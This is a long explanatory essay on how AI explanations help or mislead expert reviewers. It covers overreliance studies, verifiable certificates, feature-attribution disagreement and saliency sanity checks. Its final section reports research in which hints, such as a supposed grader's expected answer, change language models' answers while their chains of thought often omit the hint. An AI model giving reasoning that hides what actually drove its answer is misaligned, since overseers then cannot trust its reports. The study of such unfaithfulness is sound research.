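Gates and Leake describe an older system for hospital admissions that displayed a similar past case, the system's confidence, and which features made the past case more or less relevant. Another older system displayed a case that supported the opposite conclusion whenever the system's confidence fell below a threshold.

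### Seven standards for expert review

These sources, together with the reviewer's task of accepting or rejecting a decision before a deadline, suggest seven standards. A good explanation for an expert reviewer:

- answers the question the reviewer is asking, which is often why the system didn't choose the answer the reviewer had in mind
- uses the expert's concepts, such as the height of the diaphragm, in preference to the program's internal quantities
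- includes the evidence against the decision
- states how uncertain the decision is
- is faithful
- is checkable
- fits the time available

Here is how the four explanations of the X-ray reading compare:

| Standard | Heatmap | Similar cases | Counterfactual | Rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers "why not a collapse?" | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Uses the radiologist's concepts | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
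| Includes evidence against | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| States uncertainty | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Faithful | Partly | Unknown | Yes | Unknown |
| Checkable | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Fits the time available | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |

The heatmap is a poor explanation because it shows only which region influenced the system's decision, and the radiologist had already noticed the patch. It's only partly faithful because it leaves out what the system inferred from that region.

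The similar cases are more useful. The radiologist can compare the new X-ray with the one case of collapse and the four other cases, and judge which it resembles more. Studying five images takes a while. The four-to-one split also gives a rough idea of the uncertainty. But the program that searches the archive may measure similarity differently from the system that made the reading, in which case the similar cases played no part in the decision.

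The counterfactual is the only one of the four whose faithfulness is easy to confirm. An engineer can darken the patch, run the system again and see whether the reading changes, but the result doesn't help the radiologist decide what the patch is.

The rationale scores best, mainly because the radiologist can check the diaphragm in a few seconds. A language model could have written the same sentences even if the diaphragm's height had not affected the reading. But if the diaphragm is raised, the radiologist will see that the rationale is wrong and start to suspect a collapse. A vaguer rationale ("the overall appearance is typical of pneumonia") would score worse because the radiologist would have nothing specific to look for.

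The standards matter to different degrees, so adding up the scores would be a mistake. An explanation that takes two seconds to read meets the last standard but may still be useless.

### Where the standards conflict

The rationale is short because it considers only one alternative. A pale patch can also be fluid around the lung, bleeding, a tumour, or damage from a blood clot. An explanation that gave the evidence for and against each might fill a page, and a radiologist with many X-rays to read would probably skip it. One compromise is a brief explanation that the reviewer can expand, as MYCIN's users did by typing WHY again. This works only if the brief version gives reviewers some sign that they should expand it.

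Explaining a decision in the expert's concepts can make the explanation less faithful. The network may have responded to a fine texture at the patch's edge, one that radiologists have no name for. Calling it "air-filled airways" makes the explanation understandable but slightly false. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) accepts this and requires only that explanations be accurate enough for the system and its user. That seems reasonable for teaching, but for review it depends on whether the lost detail could have changed the radiologist's mind, which is hard to know in advance.

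Evidence against a system's decisions helps reviewers catch wrong ones, but it can also lead them to reject correct ones. If the system is nearly always right, a few such rejections are enough to cancel the gain.

*The What, the Why, and the How* also requires that users feel their search for an explanation has succeeded. This is a questionable aim for a reviewer, because people who feel they understand a decision have less reason to keep checking it. Yet many evaluations of explanations measure something close to that feeling.

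### How researchers measure explanations

Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, separates three measurable qualities of an explanation: plausibility, faithfulness, and whether it helps people do what they are trying to do. Sun concludes that no single measure is enough. Questionnaires about satisfaction or trust are easy to run, but they mostly measure plausibility.

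Gambetti and colleagues recommend testing medical explanations on real tasks with real clinicians. They consider simplified tasks with lay people unsuitable for medicine, and automatic tests without people suitable only for early prototypes. But real tests are expensive, and the studies Gambetti and colleagues reviewed typically involved fewer than 25 clinicians. Explanations generally increased clinicians' trust and their confidence in their diagnoses, but often took more mental effort and didn't match the way clinicians reason. The added trust can extend to wrong advice, a danger that *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* calls the "white box paradox".

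Small studies also give imprecise estimates of how often people catch errors. If 24 clinicians each review 20 cases with a system that is right 90% of the time, each sees two wrong answers. That makes 48 in total, or 24 for each of two kinds of explanation. If clinicians caught 63% of the errors with one kind and 48% with the other, the counts would be about 15 and 12, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

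Explanations that use similar cases had been tested even less. Only five of the sixteen projects that Gates and Leake surveyed had tested their explanations on people. One asked 37 people how convincing they found a past case, a rule, or no explanation for a prediction of blood alcohol. Another asked 106 experts about their confidence in the hospital admissions system.

### An experiment on ratings and proxy tasks

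The percentages in the example of the 24 clinicians come from a real experiment. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether ratings and substitute tasks predict how well people decide with an AI's help. American adults recruited online looked at 24 photographs of meals. For each meal, a simulated AI judged whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients, and it was right 75% of the time. It explained half of its answers with four photographs of similar meals and the other half with a list of the main ingredients it had recognised. Some explanations contained visible mistakes. In one, the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce.

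In one version of the experiment, 183 people were told the true fat content and had to predict the AI's answer. Researchers often use this kind of proxy task, a substitute for the real one, to test whether people understand a model. In the other version, 102 people had to judge the fat content themselves. Of these, 18 had no AI, 19 saw only its answers, and 65 saw its answers with both kinds of explanation.

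| | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred by people predicting the AI's answer | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred by people judging the fat content | 37% | 63% |
| Judgements correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Judgements correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People's preference reversed between the two tasks, so the proxy task would have misled a designer about which kind of explanation people wanted. The proxy task also didn't reveal the difference in performance, because people predicted the AI's answers equally well with both kinds (64%).

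Ratings on the real task were misleading in a different way. People trusted the AI more and found it more helpful when it listed ingredients, but they were also more likely to accept its mistakes. Each question had two possible answers, and people accepted the AI's wrong answers 52% of the time with the ingredient lists and 37% of the time with the similar meals.

Overall accuracy wouldn't have shown this either, because the two kinds of explanation didn't differ significantly across all the meals. People were right 46% of the time without the AI, 68% with its answers alone and 74% with explanations, which is about the same as the 75% the AI would have scored by itself.

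Buçinca and colleagues think mental effort is responsible. People have to study an AI's explanation to predict its answer, but they can judge a meal while barely glancing at the explanation. People in the prediction task found the ingredient lists more demanding. The researchers suspect that people in the real task avoided this effort by accepting the AI's answer.

Another study supports the idea that attention matters. When 11 people did the real task while thinking aloud, 8 preferred the similar meals, as people in the prediction task had. Having to talk about the explanations may have made them pay more attention. Gambetti and colleagues list thinking aloud among the standard methods for testing medical systems, so some of those tests may show how clinicians behave when they are unusually attentive.

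The participants weren't experts, and their mistakes about lunch had no consequences. Both experiments gave the same main results when repeated, but they don't show how often ratings mislead in medicine. They do show that people can prefer the one of two explanations that is worse for catching errors. Buçinca and colleagues also cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people were almost ten times as likely to trust a biased model when misleading explanations hid the bias.

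### What clinicians and patients want

Preferences still matter, because clinicians can ignore a tool they dislike. In *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The AI experts emphasised technical characteristics and performance figures, while the clinicians were more interested in how to use the output and what to do next. By the clinicians' standard, even the X-ray rationale is incomplete, because it doesn't mention treatment.

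The need for an explanation also varies with the job. Some of the nurses and doctors interviewed for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* saw less need for one when the system assigned a bed than when it diagnosed pneumonia, and two thought junior staff needed explanations more than senior staff did. Seven wanted explanations that fit their own way of thinking. A senior doctor who treats newborns preferred one method because "it fits with my ground truth". Four valued explanations that could either support or challenge their view. Designing explanations only to fit how clinicians think will please more of them, but it may also remove the surprises that would make them reconsider.

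Doctors and patients want slightly different explanations. In a study reported in *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), physicians and people standing in for patients considered clinical scenarios. Both groups valued explanations in terms of causes and mechanisms, but the patients' stand-ins were significantly more satisfied with counterfactuals than the physicians were. One possible reason is that a counterfactual can show people what they could change. In an example from *Imaginative Thought*, a bank customer learns that a request for $2,000 less would have succeeded. A counterfactual about a pale patch on an X-ray is less useful in this way, because a patient can't do much about the patch.

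Patients' satisfaction with an explanation is an especially poor guide to its quality. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study of nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, who used an AI tool that diagnosed skin conditions and explained its reasoning in plain language. Fluent explanations could convince people of a wrong diagnosis. This effect was much weaker in people with clinical training, but it didn't disappear.

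However, explanations of wrong answers can sometimes help. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, a study of people reading radiology reports, found cases in which the reader and the AI were both wrong, but the reader switched to the right answer after seeing the AI's explanation. The explanation apparently prompted them to think again.

Clinicians may not look at an explanation unless they disagree with the system. A clinician quoted in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, would open the explanation if the AI rated a patient as high risk and the clinician's own impression was moderate or low, but probably not if the two matched. Two studies in the review *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* found explanations more important when the AI's answer might differ from the clinician's. One would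 expect this from van Fraassen and Lipton, since disagreement gives the clinician a foil. Opening explanations only after a disagreement also saves time, but if the radiologist and the system both mistake a collapsed lung for pneumonia, the radiologist has no reason to open the explanation and find the one similar case that was a collapse.

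## When can an expert check an answer without redoing the work?

The radiologist can check the height of the diaphragm in seconds, but a normal diaphragm doesn't prove that the patient has pneumonia. For some other tasks an explanation can prove the answer, and checking the proof takes far less work than finding the answer. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations improve individual decisions only so far as they make such checking possible. An explanation may be faithful, clear and phrased in the expert's own terms, but on their theory it won't lead to better decisions unless the expert can use it to verify the answer. (They don't extend this to other uses of explanations, such as auditing a system.)

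### Mazes and exam timetables

Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. The AI has to say whether any path leads from the entrance to the exit. If it answers only "yes", a person has to solve the maze to check it. If it also draws the path, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. The person can then accept every answer whose path crosses no wall and work only on the other mazes, so the two can do better together than either could alone, even if the AI is less accurate than the person.

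The path is a certificate, extra information that makes a correct answer quick to confirm. Many harder problems have certificates too. Suppose a school wants to fit 30 exams into three time slots, and 60 pairs of exams can't share a slot because some students take both. There are about 206 trillion ways to assign the slots, and perhaps none of them works. But anyone can confirm a finished timetable by checking that the exams in each of the 60 pairs are in different slots.

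Fok and Weld use the same problem in its abstract form, colouring the points of a network so that no two connected points have the same colour. It belongs to NP, the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check quickly. It is also NP-complete, so a fast way to solve it would provide a fast way to solve every other problem in NP. Nobody has found one, and the time the known methods take can grow exponentially with the number of exams.

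These certificates can prove only a "yes". If the AI's path crosses a wall, that path fails, but the maze may still have another that works. Similarly, a timetable with a clash doesn't show that every timetable has one. To prove a "no", the AI would need a different kind of certificate. For a maze on paper, it could highlight an unbroken line of wall that separates the entrance from the exit. For the exams, nobody knows of a type of certificate for "no" that is always short. A reviewer may therefore be able to check a system when it gives one answer but not when it gives the other.

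A small change to the question can also make a certificate useless. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits, where the AI has to say which is nearest. A path to one exit doesn't show that the others are further away. They predict that people would do better if the AI drew the shortest path to each exit, but this seems too optimistic, because each path proves only that an exit is no further away than that path's length. The AI may have missed a shorter path to one of the other exits.

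Two explanations can take the same form, yet only one may let a reader check the answer without redoing the work. If asked where Einstein was born, an AI might answer "Ulm" and highlight the sentence in an encyclopedia that says so. That sentence is enough for a reader who trusts the encyclopedia. If asked whether a film review is positive, the AI might answer "yes" and highlight the reviewer's praise for the special effects. But the review might end by calling the film terrible, and the reader would have to read the whole review to find that out, which was the original task.

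Fok and Weld consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to a single decision, for a related reason. A path that leads out of the maze proves there is a way out, even if a different program drew it afterwards.

### Twenty-nine comparisons

To test the theory against published experiments, Fok and Weld listed 29 combinations of task and explanation type. For each, they noted whether the explanation let people verify the answer, and whether people and AI together outperformed both people alone and the AI alone.

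| | Complementary performance | None | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation allowed verification | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Explanation did not | 0 | 21 | 3 |

The five successes involved mazes, quiz questions, questions answerable from Wikipedia, and two sets of multiple-choice questions that people worked through interactively with a language model. Most of the 21 failures used feature-importance explanations for tasks such as predicting someone's income or whether a defendant would reoffend.

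In the three unclear cases, people and AI did better together, but they also did so without explanations. Two of these cases come from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), which points out a flaw in earlier experiments. When an AI is much more accurate than the people it advises, anything that makes them agree with it more often will raise their accuracy, so an explanation can look helpful merely because it is persuasive.

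Bansal and colleagues chose examples on which people and AI did about equally well. They recruited 1,626 people online, and those who passed a screening test judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time. Others also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the AI, and they were right 88% of the time. The explanations for the logic questions, which were short arguments that one of the researchers had adapted from a preparation book or written in the same style, didn't help either.

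The averages were flat because two effects roughly cancelled out. Explanations tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, they made people less accurate on the beer reviews and the logic questions, but not on the book reviews, possibly because most people could see the AI's mistakes there for themselves.

Fok and Weld's table fits their theory perfectly, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. They decided themselves which explanations allowed verification, after the results had been published. Several entries come from the same papers. The tasks in the top row also differ from the rest in other ways, since most have a definite answer that someone can look up or work out. One of the five successes is doubtful too. Bansal and colleagues, who included Fok and Weld, had listed the quiz experiment among those without complementary performance because the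 AI was better than top trivia players.

### Is it worth the effort?

A certificate helps only if people bother to check it. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) propose that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, though not always consciously. If checking an explanation is as much work as doing the task, many will accept the AI's answer without checking. For example, if the AI explains its calorie estimate for a photographed meal by listing the ingredients, estimating the calories in each one is about as hard as estimating them from the photograph. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that the effort of checking explains why explanations failed to reduce overreliance in many earlier experiments.

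Five studies with 731 people recruited online tested the idea. People had to say which of a maze's four exits the entrance led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit, and its accuracy was usually 80%, close to the 83.5% that people had scored alone in a pilot. When the AI was wrong, the path it showed went through a wall.

| What the researchers varied | New participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the maze, with or without a highlighted path | 340 | The path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares) but not in the smaller ones |
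| Directions in words ("left, up, right...") in place of the highlighted path | 170 | More overreliance than with the highlighted path, and about as much as with no explanation |
| A path that stopped or turned blue where it crossed a wall | 31 | No overreliance among the 15 people who saw the path turn blue |
| A bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents for each right answer | 114 | Less overreliance with the larger bonus |
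| The pay people would give up to have the path | 76 | They gave up more in harder mazes, and more for a highlighted path than for directions in words |

For anyone designing explanations, the most useful comparison is between the highlighted path and the written directions. Both contain the same information and prove the answer. But following several dozen written turns through a maze is tedious, and people given the directions accepted wrong answers about as often as people given no explanation. Whether a reader can check an explanation depends on how much work it saves that particular reader, as well as on what it proves.

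The bonuses also fit the theory. The AI was wrong in about a quarter of the mazes in that study, so someone who checked every answer could expect to earn at most a quarter of a cent more per maze at the lower rate, and about 12 cents more at the higher rate. By the same logic, people will check less as systems improve. A system that is right 98% of the time makes a tenth as many errors as one that is right 80% of the time, so checking it brings a tenth of the benefit.

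The blue path is a less practical finding, because a program that can mark where its path crosses a maze wall has already detected its own mistake and could have looked for another exit. Vasconcelos and colleagues also point out that their explanations were perfect by design, that mistakes in a maze harm no one, and that some people enjoyed the puzzles.

### Sources and evidence

A source can let someone check the answer to a factual question without redoing the work. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults difficult questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. The researchers prepared answers in advance with commercial language models and presented them as coming from an AI called Theta. Half the answers were right. Some answers came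 with a paragraph of explanation, some with three links to real and generally accurate sources, some with both and some with neither.

| Theta's answer came with | People accepted it when right | People accepted it when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

People accepted more wrong answers than right ones in the first row because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made them accept more of both. Sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, as a certificate should.

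The effect was modest, partly because 189 of the 308 people never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. People chose whether to click, so some of that difference may be due to the kind of people who clicked.

Some explanations contained evidence against their own conclusions. Theta answered "yes" to the question about Brazil, then gave the populations as 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. Kim and colleagues found contradictions in three of the twelve explanations of wrong answers. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers that came with a contradictory explanation and 83% of those with a consistent one. So they did notice contradictions but usually accepted the answer anyway, even though checking the one about Brazil takes only a rough division.

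A better model's mistakes may not be easier to spot. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a reader can tell right answers from wrong ones after seeing a model's justification. The most accurate models tended to score among the lowest. For one model, preference optimization (training on pairs of answers, one labelled as better) made wrong solutions to school arithmetic problems harder to detect, perhaps because it made all the solutions read more smoothly. Language models did most of the judging, so the results may not fully apply to people.

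Zhu and colleagues tested 19 students on competition mathematics. The students judged 83.6% of answers correctly without a justification and 80.9% with one, a difference of about four judgements out of 152. This difference is too small to show that the justifications did harm, but there is no sign that they helped. Rewording the justifications didn't help AI models acting as judges. These models improved only when the researchers added new information, by comparing a solution with the answering model's other attempts at the same problem or by checking facts against an outside source.

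Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) made such information easier to reach in *Show me the evidence*. They asked 208 people without special expertise to assess claims from fact-checking websites, such as that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. An AI judged each claim true or false, and was right about half of them. People could open two short evidence documents on the same screen, and then chose between using the AI's judgement and doing more research.

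Participants often used the evidence, unlike Theta's links. Almost two thirds opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Participants used the AI's judgement 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong. Adding a rationale made no significant difference to these figures, but people with a rationale were less likely to open all the evidence (about 56%, against 83% without one). Eye tracking in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) suggested that people similarly looked at the explanation instead of the plan they were judging.

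It is debatable how much of this was checking and how much was redoing the task. In early trials, Warren and colleagues asked people whether the claims were true, with no time limit, and several read the evidence and ignored the AI. The researchers then changed the question and set a five-minute limit per claim. When the evidence is two short documents, reading it takes little longer than reading an explanation. But an expert with a 300-page patient file would need the AI to point to the right page.

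### How good does the reviewer have to be?

The formula in the opening section fits only yes-or-no decisions. With more possible answers, a reviewer may replace one wrong answer with another. This takes a new formula, with the letters defined afresh:

- *a* is the probability that the AI is right
- *h* is the probability that the human is right when working alone
- *d* is the share of the AI's wrong answers that the reviewer rejects
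- *f* is the share of the AI's right answers that the reviewer rejects

A final answer can be right because the reviewer accepted a right answer, because the reviewer rejected a right answer and then found it again, or because the reviewer rejected a wrong answer and replaced it with a right one. Review beats the AI alone when these add up to more than *a*:

*a*(1 − *f*) + *a*·*f*·*h* + (1 − *a*)·*d*·*h* > *a*

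which simplifies to

(1 − *a*)·*d*·*h* > *a*·*f*·(1 − *h*).

Expert review raises an AI system's accuracy if the reviewer fixes more errors than they introduce. Suppose the AI is right in 800 of 1,000 cases, and the reviewer working alone is right in 70%. The reviewer rejects half of the AI's 200 wrong answers and a fifth of its 800 right ones, then answers the rejected cases with the same 70% accuracy. They correct 70 of the 100 wrong answers they rejected and replace 48 of the 160 right ones with wrong answers, so the total number of right answers rises from 800 to 822.

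Suppose the same reviewer checks an AI that is right in 980 of 1,000 cases. The reviewer rejects 10 of the 20 wrong answers and corrects 7, but also rejects 196 right answers and makes about 59 of them wrong. The number of right answers falls from 980 to 928, although the reviewer is just as good as before at telling right answers from wrong ones.

For a human who is right 70% of the time, the requirements grow quickly with the AI's accuracy:

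| AI's accuracy | *d* must exceed *f* by a factor of | Most right answers a reviewer could reject, even after catching every error |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.7 | 58% |
| 90% | 3.9 | 26% |
| 95% | 8.1 | 12% |
| 98% | 21 | 4.8% |

In the fact-checking experiment, *d* was 64% and *f* was 27%, a ratio of 2.4. If the people who chose "more research" had then found the right answer 70% of the time, their review would have improved on an AI with up to about 85% accuracy. With a 90% success rate, the limit would have been about 96%. The formula leaves out the time the research would have taken.

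The readers of Theta's answers did much worse. Their questions had only two possible answers, so to improve on the AI's accuracy, *a*, they needed a ratio of *d* to *f* above *a*/(1 − *a*). That threshold is 1 for an AI that is right half the time and 4 for one that is right 80% of the time. With sources alone, people reached a ratio of 1.2 and beat Theta by a few percentage points. If they had judged the answers of an AI with 80% accuracy in the same way, they would have lowered its accuracy to about 65%.

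The formula assumes that *h* is the same for all rejected cases, which probably isn't true. Reviewers who reject a right answer often do so because they already have a wrong one in mind, so they are unlikely to then find the right one. The AI's errors may also fall on cases that are hard for everyone. Both would make review less useful than the table suggests. But people can easily fix mistakes that are obvious to them.

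*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves conditions under which a human and an AI together outperform either alone, without assuming a particular way of combining their answers. This advantage depends on each correcting the other's errors. The paper also describes a "dominance trap" in seven clinical case studies, in which people correct a much stronger AI less often. If so, *d* falls when the table requires it to rise.

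Experts can avoid redoing some of the work by reviewing only the cases where the AI is less confident. In the beer experiment, Bansal and colleagues split the 50 reviews into halves according to the AI's confidence. The AI got 24 of 25 right in the more confident half and 18 of 25 in the other. Someone who accepted its answers in the first half and judged the second half without help, at the usual human accuracy of 82%, would expect to get 24 + 20.5 = 44.5 right. That is 89%, the same accuracy people achieved with the confidence scores. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found the same pattern among people who rated factual accuracy. The AI was more accurate than they were when it was confident, but less accurate when it wasn't.

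A certificate can help a reviewer decide which answers to accept more reliably than the AI's confidence can, because it doesn't depend on the AI's estimate of itself. Suppose the AI is right in 800 of 1,000 cases, and a quick check can confirm 480 of those. The reviewer accepts the 480 and works through the other 520 alone. At 70% accuracy, the reviewer gets 364 of them right, for a total of 844. That is more than the AI (800) or the reviewer (700) would get right alone, even though the check confirmed fewer than half of the cases and exposed no errors.

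Even a bad AI is useful if it gives full certificates, which are explanations that always show whether its answer is right. Fok and Weld imagine such an AI that sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right only 10% of the time. With its help, a person who is right 80% of the time alone would reach 82%, and one who is right 50% of the time would reach 55%.

### When nothing can certify the answer

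No explanation can prove that a prisoner will or won't commit another crime after release, because the outcome depends partly on events that nobody can foresee, such as whether the person finds work. Fok and Weld give the example of two loan applicants with identical details. The AI makes the same prediction for both, but only one repays the loan. The prediction must be wrong for one of them, and no reviewer could have known which.

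Fok and Weld conclude that a reviewer should rely on whichever was more likely to be right, the human or the AI, given what was known at the time. They think it is unfair to judge reviewers by how each case turned out. An explanation can still affect the choice of whom to rely on if it reveals a serious flaw, and they give the example of an AI that diagnoses lung cancer and highlights something outside the lung. But they think such obvious flaws are rare, because an AI often gives a believable explanation for a bad decision. Even a bad explanation doesn't prove that the decision is wrong, so the reviewer still has to work out the answer from scratch.

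Partial checks work better on the facts behind a prediction. A reviewer who can't verify that someone will reoffend can still verify that the three earlier convictions in the explanation belong to that person. Suppose a tool makes yes-or-no predictions for 1,000 people, 50 of whom have a mistake in their records. It is right for 70% of the people with accurate records but only 60% of those 50, so it gets 665 + 30 = 695 predictions right. If a reviewer corrects the 50 records and runs the tool again, the total rises to 700.

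Five more correct predictions in a thousand is a small gain, but it matters to the people concerned, and comparing a list of convictions with a court file takes little time. The reviewer could easily lose that gain, however. If the reviewer also reversed one in ten of the other 950 predictions on hunches no better than chance, about 67 correct predictions would become wrong and 29 wrong ones would become correct.

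## Does the explanation describe what the machine did?

A reviewer can check a list of convictions against the court file, but the file doesn't show whether the convictions influenced the prediction. The tool may have relied on the defendant's postcode and listed the convictions anyway. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) uses a similar example to explain why researchers shouldn't confuse faithful explanations with plausible ones. A judge who finds an explanation convincing will take it for the model's actual reasoning and may act on it. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation could be the worst kind to have in a courtroom.

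People can't tell by reading an explanation whether it is faithful. Anyone who knew the model well enough to tell wouldn't need the explanation. An explanation can also improve users' decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the punctuation less convincing and accept fewer wrong answers, even though nothing the program highlighted had affected the model.

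### How to test an explanation

Researchers therefore compare the explanation with the model's behaviour. Suppose a lender's system puts an applicant's risk of default at 70%, and the explanation gives an unpaid debt as the main reason. Researchers could make four changes:

- Delete the debt from the application and run the system again. The risk should fall a lot, perhaps to 30%.
- Delete everything except the debt. The risk should stay near 70%.
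- Change a detail that has no effect on the risk, such as the spelling of a street name. The explanation should stay the same.
- Replace the model with one that works differently. The explanation should change.

If the explanation is a rule for deciding applications, such as "refuse anyone who owes more than $5,000", researchers can also apply it to other applicants and count how often it gives the same decision as the model.

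None of these tests is conclusive. If the debt has also lowered the applicant's credit score, deleting only the debt may hardly change the predicted risk, even though the model relied on it. An application with nearly everything deleted is unlike anything in the training data, and the model may react to the blanks.

Jacovi and Goldberg add that every explanation simplifies, so a determined researcher can always find some input for which it misdescribes the model. They would rather measure how faithful a method is for particular tasks and inputs than declare it faithful or unfaithful in general. They would also test models that developers call readable, because the developers could be wrong.

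### LIME and SHAP

Like SHAP, LIME is a popular method for calculating feature importance. To explain a prediction about one patient, LIME makes many altered copies of the patient's record and collects the model's prediction for each. It then fits a simple formula to those predictions, usually a weighted sum of the inputs, and gives the most influence to the copies most similar to the original record. The weights in the formula are the explanation. They are faithful to the model only to the extent that the formula's predictions match the model's for patients like this one.

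SHAP divides the difference between a patient's prediction and the average prediction among the inputs. It adds the inputs one at a time and records how much each changes the prediction. The result depends on the order, so SHAP averages over all possible orders. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk of death for the average patient, 20% given only this patient's breathing rate, 14% given only the patient's age, and 34% given both. Breathing rate adds 10 percentage points if it is added first and 20 if it is added second, so SHAP attributes 15 points to breathing rate and the remaining 9 to age.

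| Order | Breathing rate adds | Age adds |
|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate, then age | 10 points | 14 points |
| Age, then breathing rate | 20 points | 4 points |
| Average | 15 points | 9 points |

The two averages add up to the 24 points that separate this patient from the average. Twenty inputs can be ordered in more than two quintillion ways, so programs use shortcuts.

The two methods can give different results even when both describe the model correctly. Suppose the predicted risk jumps when the breathing rate passes 30 and is otherwise flat. The patient's rate is 36. If LIME's altered copies all have rates above 30, it will give breathing rate no weight, because the changes don't affect the predicted risk. SHAP will give it a large weight, because it compares the patient with the average patient.

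Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One described a refused loan for which one method showed a bankruptcy as a factor in favour of refusal and another showed it as a factor against refusal. This person would have trusted the prediction with the first explanation but not with the second. The data scientist was judging plausibility, based on what a sensible lender would do and not on what the model did.

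Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets and found that they often disagreed, across several types of model and data. One measure of agreement was the share of top features that two explanations had in common, so two lists of five with three features in common would score 0.6. They also showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

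*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. This would spare users some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

### Heatmaps of an untrained network

Heatmaps for images failed a more basic test. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned values in trained image-recognition networks with random numbers, one layer after another, and redrew the heatmaps at each stage. By the end, the network could no longer recognize birds or anything else, so a faithful heatmap for a bird photograph should have looked completely different.

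Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM produced almost the same heatmaps throughout. Two simpler methods, the plain gradient and GradCAM, passed the test. Other methods had mixed results. Their heatmaps still showed the outline of the bird but scrambled which parts counted for and against the answer, a change that someone looking at the picture could easily have missed.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised the labels of their training images but labelled new images no better than chance. Some of the heatmaps for these networks still highlighted sensible parts of the picture.

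The researchers found that the failed heatmaps looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in any image without a trained model. A radiologist would probably think a heatmap that traces the edge of a pale patch is reasonable, but a network that has learned nothing about lungs could produce such a heatmap.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later reported that whether a method passes depends on the task. When images contained several objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation now highlighted that object, and its heatmaps differed visibly from those of an untrained network. In a photograph of a single bird, there is little else to highlight, so a good heatmap and a meaningless one can look alike. Hospitals would therefore have to test a heatmap method on the kind of image they plan to use it for.

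### Hints that change the answer

Researchers test language models in a similar way, by adding a hint to a question:

1. They give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. They ask again, but add that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D.
3. If the model now answers D, they conclude that the hint changed its answer.
4. They check whether the chain of thought mentions the professor.

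The share of changed answers for which the model mentions the hint is often called its faithfulness rate.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, summarises the earlier experiments. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that suggested answers and patterns in the worked examples before a question swayed models that never mentioned these influences. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two models trained to reason at length before answering. When a hint changed the model's answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so detail was not a sign that an explanation was faithful.

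Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and 498 exam questions. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. The hints changed the models' answers in 10,276 cases.

| Hint | Mentioned when it changed the answer |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Hidden tags in the question contain this answer | 69.9% |
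| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone took this answer from a database without permission | 79.4% |

The average was 69.7%, and individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its rate in 2025. To explain the increase, Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the company may have updated the model, and that the standard for counting a mention was looser.

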